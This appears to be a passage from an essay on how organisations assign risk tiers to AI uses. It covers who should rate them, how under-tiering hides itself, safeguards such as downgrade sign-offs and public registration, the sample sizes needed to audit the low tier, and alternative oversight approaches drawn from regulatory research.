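In nearly every scheme, someone in the organisation that wants to use the AI assigns the first tier, often the person who asked for it. Auditors rarely rate AI uses themselves, so most wrong tiers will be found only if the organisation's own procedure catches them.

### Four possible raters

Suppose an insurer wants software to pick which claims go to its fraud investigators. The claims manager who wants to launch it could set the tier. So could an independent risk team, the insurance regulator, or a program that reads the form.

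| Rater | Information | Reason to rate low | Reason to rate high | Cost of a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Knows how staff really use the output | A faster launch and less paperwork | Little, except fear of blame later | Under an hour |
| Independent risk team | Can compare many uses, but gets its facts from the owner | Less work and fewer quarrels | Protection from blame, and a case for more staff | Several hours |
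| Regulator | Sees many firms, but little of any one use | Too few inspectors for more high ratings | Blame after a scandal, and sometimes fees | Days, usually after launch |
| Software | Only the form and documents | None of its own, though its designers may have one | The same | Seconds, plus the time to check its results |

The claims manager has the best information, but also the strongest reason to leave some of it out. She may know that investigators are too busy to do more than glance at most flagged claims before rejecting them. If the form asks whether a person makes the final decision, she can truthfully answer yes, and the tool will look much safer than it is.

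Independent raters have interests too. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012), a study of how environmental regulators in the UK and Ireland deal with low-risk sites, describes pressures to rate risks both higher and lower. Divisions of an agency can "bid up" their risks to attract resources, while officials who are reluctant to intervene can mark risks down. An agency may also limit the number of risks it rates as high to what its staff can manage. If firms in higher categories pay higher fees, the agency has a reason to put more firms in those categories.

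A company's risk team could feel the same pressures. If the team charges business units for each full review, it gains from rating AI uses too high. If it has a fixed number of review hours, it gains from rating them too low, especially late in the year when the hours have run out. To check whether its ratings tend to be too high or too low, a company could start by looking at how it funds the team.

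A regulator can't realistically rate every use. If it supervised 200 firms with 400 uses each and spent four hours on each rating, it would need 320,000 hours, or about 200 full-time staff. It can check a firm's method and re-rate a few uses, but even that depends on the reviewers' skill. In New York City, state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at companies where the city had found one.

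Software that assigns tiers is cheap and rates identical forms the same way. In the studies of the EU's AI Act, it also tended to err on the high side, the safer direction. But a team that gets a high rating can reword its answers and try again. Meta's automated reviews may have the same weakness, since they start from the product team's own answers. To catch this, a company could keep every version of a form and have someone read any form whose tier fell after an edit.

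The owner should state the facts and sign for them, software should propose a tier, and the risk team should decide. Someone who reports to neither the owner nor the risk team should then re-rate a sample. Every rater must still judge whose harm matters most. *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2016) argues that choosing which risks to put first is inescapably normative and political.

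### How under-tiering hides itself

Owners complain about over-tiering, but under-tiering reduces the very checking that would reveal it.

Suppose 100 of a company's AI uses have a serious fault, 50 in the high tier and 50 wrongly in the low tier. If full review finds 80% of the faults in the high tier and light review finds 10% of those in the low tier, reviewers will find 40 and 5 respectively. Half of the faults are in the low tier, but 89% of the known ones are in the high tier, which looks like proof that the scheme works. If the company then adjusts its scorecard to fit its records of known faults, it will probably keep putting such uses in the low tier.

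Complaints can make up for some of this, but only where people can see the harm. Officials told Black and Baldwin that they often learned about changes in risk from complaints. The two write that complaints work when "the water has turned purple" but are largely useless for diffuse pollution, which is hard to see or trace. A customer who gets an absurd answer from a chatbot will complain, but an applicant whom a program ranked 900th won't, because she doesn't know about the ranking.

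A low rating can also take away the information people need to object. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an annotated text of the EU law, includes a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by a decision based on most of the listed high-risk systems. If a provider has wrongly exempted its hiring tool, the employer will assume that this right doesn't apply. Rejected applicants, the people most likely to spot the mistake, may then never hear that software was involved.

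### Safeguards against a low rating

Under a **rebuttable presumption**, a tool whose use is on the list of high-tier uses, such as hiring, stays in the high tier until its owner proves otherwise, even if the owner leaves an answer on the form blank. Without the presumption, a reviewer who suspects that the tool belongs in the high tier has to prove it. The owner's easiest way around the presumption is to describe the use so that it doesn't seem to be on the list, so someone other than the owner should decide whether the presumption applies.

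Written reasons for a tier help if another person can test them. An auditor could check "A recruiter reads every application before she sees the score" in an afternoon, whereas "The tool only supports our recruiters" is almost impossible to check. The owner who wrote the more specific reason will also find it harder to claim later that the form was unclear.

Checks also need to carry consequences for wrong ratings. Article 80 of the EU's AI Act provides for a fine if a provider misclassified its system to escape the rules, or if it fails to fix the problem in time. A provider that was careless but then complies faces no fine under that article. This is fair to companies that misread a difficult law, but it gives providers little reason to check their own ratings carefully before anyone asks.

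Requiring a **second signature for downgrades** makes it harder to lower a tier than to raise one. It works best if the second signer has independent evidence. Suppose owners propose 40 unjustified downgrades a year. A signer who talks to each tool's users and catches 70% of the unjustified downgrades would let 12 through, while one who only rereads the owner's form and catches 10% would let 36 through. The signer also shouldn't report to a manager whose launch is waiting on the decision.

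**Public registration** lets people who owe the organisation nothing, such as competitors, journalists and applicants, question a tier. In May 2026, EU negotiators kept the registration requirement for systems that providers exempt from the high-risk class, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, calls registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability, but it removes from each entry the summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption and the list of countries where the system is on the market.

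An outsider will therefore be able to read that a hiring tool is exempt because it performs, say, a "preparatory task", but not why the provider believes this. The full assessment goes only to an authority that asks for it. The public entry can still lead someone to ask questions, but it contains far fewer claims that anyone could show to be false.

**Minimum controls for every tier** reduce the harm from wrong ratings but don't prevent them. A company might require each use to have a named owner, a log, an off switch and a contact for complaints. It could also set rules that apply whether or not a use is on the inventory, such as requiring a person to read every job application before it is rejected. In environmental law, Scotland and the Netherlands similarly control some low-risk activities through general rules that bind even operators who have never notified the regulator. Black and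 Baldwin warn that such rules work badly with people who don't know about them, which would also be true of employees who have never read their company's AI policy.

**Events that force re-tiering** matter most for uses that could become more dangerous before the next scheduled review. Black and Baldwin sort low risks by whether they can change or build up between reviews, and by whether they are inherently low or low only because of good controls. The AI examples below are not theirs.

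| Type of low risk | Example | What the organisation should watch |
|---|---|---|
| Low in itself, and stable | A tool that renames scanned files | Very little |
| Low because of controls, and stable | A chatbot that can only quote approved text | Whether the restriction still works |
| Low in itself, but may change or build up | An assistant for drafting letters | New purposes and growing volume |
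| Low because of controls, but may change or build up | A ranking tool whose results a recruiter checks | Whether the recruiter still has time to check |

A trigger tied to the wrong kind of change will miss the uses in the last two rows. According to the text on EUR-Lex, a system already on the market when the EU's high-risk duties begin generally comes under them only if its *design* changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2030. A vendor could sell an unchanged hiring tool to a hundred times as many private employers without setting off this trigger.

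### What a sample of the low tier can show

To find mistakes that leave no evidence, someone has to check uses that nobody has reason to suspect. Suppose an organisation has 2,000 low-tier uses, picks 60 at random, and has a second reviewer rate each one again after talking to the people who use it. She finds no mistakes.

If a share *p* of the 2,000 ratings is wrong, the chance that 60 random checks all miss the mistakes is about (1 − *p*)^60. When *p* is 4.9%, that chance is 5%. A clean sample therefore lets the organisation say with 95% confidence that no more than 4.9% of the ratings are wrong, which could still mean 97 uses. The general formula for a clean sample of *n*, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small medical trials, is

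*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Doctors often divide three by the number of cases, a shortcut that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise consider an operation safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. For 60 uses, it gives 5%, or 100 mistakes.

| Uses checked, with no mistake found | Highest plausible error rate | Mistakes among 2,000 | Hours, at 4 per check |
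|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 97 | 240 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 40 | 600 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 | 1,200 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 10 | 2,400 |

Doubling the sample roughly halves the limit, so each extra hour of checking lowers it by less. Going from 60 checks to 150 takes 360 hours and lowers the limit by 57 mistakes. Going from 300 to 600 takes 1,200 hours and lowers it by 10. The formula slightly overstates the limit for large samples, because a use that has been checked can't contain an undetected mistake. *Missing data as data* makes this point about samples that come close to the whole population. If the reviewer checked 1,000 of the 2,000 uses, the formula would give a limit of 6 mistakes, but the true limit is 4.

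If one of the 60 ratings is wrong, the limit rises to about 7.7%, or 153 uses. The organisation should then correct that rating and look for others like it.

The result also depends on how good the second reviewer is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that found no harm to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the reviewer recognises only half of the wrong ratings she sees, finding none in a sample of 60 is compatible with as many as 195 mistakes instead of 97. The organisation can measure how many she catches by slipping some uses it knows are in the wrong tier into her sample.

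The figure of 97 is a cautious upper limit, not a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such a limit can backfire when people use it in later decisions. A manager who expected 97 mistakes might set aside 7,760 hours for full reviews at 80 hours each. But if every error rate seemed equally likely before the check, the best estimate afterwards is 1 in 62, or about 32 mistakes. Another common starting assumption gives about 16.

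Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from real information rather than either convention. If last year's check found 6 wrong ratings out of 200 and nothing important has changed since, combining the two samples gives 6 out of 260, which suggests about 46 wrong ratings.

Sampling can also pay for itself. A four-hour check at $130 an hour costs $520, so if 1 rating in 62 is wrong, the organisation spends about $32,000 for each mistake it finds. Leaving a material use in the low tier cost $190,000 in the earlier calculation of where to draw the line between tiers.

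An organisation that suspects where the mistakes are can look there first. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 uses process data about individuals. If a sample of 60 from that group contains no mistakes, the whole group probably has at most about 20. Those checks don't cover the other 1,600 uses, so a few checks should still be chosen at random from the full 2,000.

### Neglected sites and outdated categories

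Some critics think that tiers mislead the people who rely on them, which better checking wouldn't fix. In Black and Baldwin's account, "low risk" means "low priority". The label describes how an agency has decided to treat a site compared with others, and an agency with a less risky sector could rate the same site high risk. People who forget this may take the label as a finding that the site is safe.

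Black and Baldwin argue that neglecting low-risk sites is dangerous because managers can become complacent, production processes can change, and small harms can add up. For example, thousands of farms might each let a little fertiliser run into the same river. A regulator that rates farms one by one would rate each as low risk and miss the large risk from spreading fertiliser as a practice. A company that rates AI uses one at a time can similarly miss the risk from a model that several of those uses share.

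Black and Baldwin's survey of 111 officials at four agencies found that most agencies used the same methods for low-risk sites as for high-risk ones, only less often or less intensively. Field staff were fairly satisfied with this, but people in strategic posts were less so. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show how much harm the agencies missed. They also cite research suggesting that inspections can have little effect on compliance, and that longer gaps between them make little or no difference. If that holds for AI, organisations lose less by checking their low tier rarely than critics fear, but AI uses can change much faster than a farm does, so longer gaps may matter more.

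In a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, Michael Hsu warns that the categories themselves can be too broad, as AAA ratings were in the early 2000s, or out of date. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, bankers and supervisors classified deposits by distinctions such as retail or wholesale, and interest-bearing or not. When customers lost confidence, the distinction that mattered was whether a deposit was insured, and uninsured customers rushed to withdraw their money. An AI tiering form that covers purpose and money but not access to passwords could fail in the same way.

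Hsu adds that such errors can compound, because people adapt to the categories. Once complex mortgage products could get an AAA rating, banks had a reason to make more of them. If requiring a human to click "approve" takes a hiring tool out of the top tier, vendors will add that step, and the lower tier will fill with tools it wasn't meant to cover.

This is a good argument for revising tiers often and checking them against actual outcomes, but not for abandoning them. Hsu himself lists risk tiering among the useful practices at leading institutions. The remedies the critics prefer also need categories, because an auditor can't call a rating wrong without some idea of the right one.

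### Would something else work better?

The simplest alternative is to give every use the same light review. Nobody would have a reason to understate a use's risk on the form, and no use could be in the wrong tier. But the company with 400 uses would spend four hours on the tool that drafts its credit memos, the same as on the one that summarises its meetings. Treating everyone alike can also leave each with very little attention. According to a 2007 parliamentary report that Black and Baldwin cite, Britain's workplace-safety regulator inspected a firm on average once every 14.5 years.

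Random audits are harder to game because an owner can't lower her chance of an audit by describing her tool as harmless. Choosing which uses to audit also takes almost no work. Black and Baldwin add that random audits aren't unfair to the people audited, who are merely unlucky, and that publicity can make the audits an effective deterrent. If they replaced tiers completely, though, they would waste most of the effort. With 6,000 hours, the company could fully review 75 of its 400 uses, so each year the credit memo tool would have an 81% chance of getting no full review.

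Another option is to rate the people responsible instead of the use. The UK's tax authority groups businesses that pay value-added tax by how it expects them to respond to the law, and Australia's groups taxpayers by how likely they are to pay. Black and Baldwin combine the two approaches in a grid that sets the four types of low risk against the operator's willingness and ability to comply. They suggest light oversight for all four types when the operator is willing and able, and medium or high-intensity oversight when the operator is neither.

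A company could treat its own departments this way and check the ratings of a careless team more often. But a department with an excellent record can still launch a dangerous tool, and less frequent checks would then delay its discovery. Black and Baldwin also point out that some breaches do more damage than others, so judging the operator's attitude can't replace judging the use.

Liability after harm would let a company skip the forecast. It could review whatever it liked and pay for the damage it caused, which would give it a reason to use everything it knows. But many victims never find out they were harmed or can't prove their case. Suppose a full review costs $10,000 more than a light one and prevents $200,000 of harm to customers. If customers recover only a twentieth of their losses, the full review saves the company $10,000 in compensation, so the company gains nothing by doing it.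 Compensation also can't undo some harms, such as a late diagnosis.

Defenders of tiering can reply that each of these alternatives also allocates scarce attention. Uniform review gives the same amount to uses that need very different amounts. Random audits leave the choice to chance, and rating departments favours those with a good record. Liability leaves it to people who notice the harm and can afford a lawyer. Tiering at least requires someone to state a reason that others can dispute. This seems right, but it doesn't show that an organisation should allocate *all* of its attention by tier.

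Regulators outside AI mostly mix the methods. The US tax authority audits returns it suspects, and some others for research. Food regulators inspect riskier businesses more often, and the UK's Food Standards Agency has added self-assessment for low-risk ones. It also began to count education and advice as part of local authorities' enforcement work, after research showed they were effective. Rating food sites separately has limits, because meat from one contaminated source can end up in thousands of products.

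The most direct evidence for a mixed approach comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency's Environmental Results Program. Small businesses certify their own compliance, and inspectors visit some businesses they have targeted and others they pick at random. Black and Baldwin report that this combination improved compliance in several states. This result is encouraging for a company that lets owners rate their own low-tier uses and then checks a sample. But better compliance doesn't necessarily mean less harm, and the result doesn't show how the mixed approach compares with tiering alone.

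An organisation could monitor a very large low tier more cheaply by borrowing an approach regulators favoured for septic tanks. England, Wales and Ireland have hundreds of thousands of these tanks, far too many to inspect regularly, and most owners don't think about them or know how to maintain them. In a workshop using the grid, regulators favoured testing the water downstream first and inspecting individual tanks where it was polluted. LSE's *making waste treatment safer business* reports that the English and Scottish agencies later used the framework to review how they regulate small sewage discharges. An organisation with 2,000 low-tier AI uses could similarly track appeals, corrections and refunds across all of them, and send a reviewer to the departments where the numbers rise.
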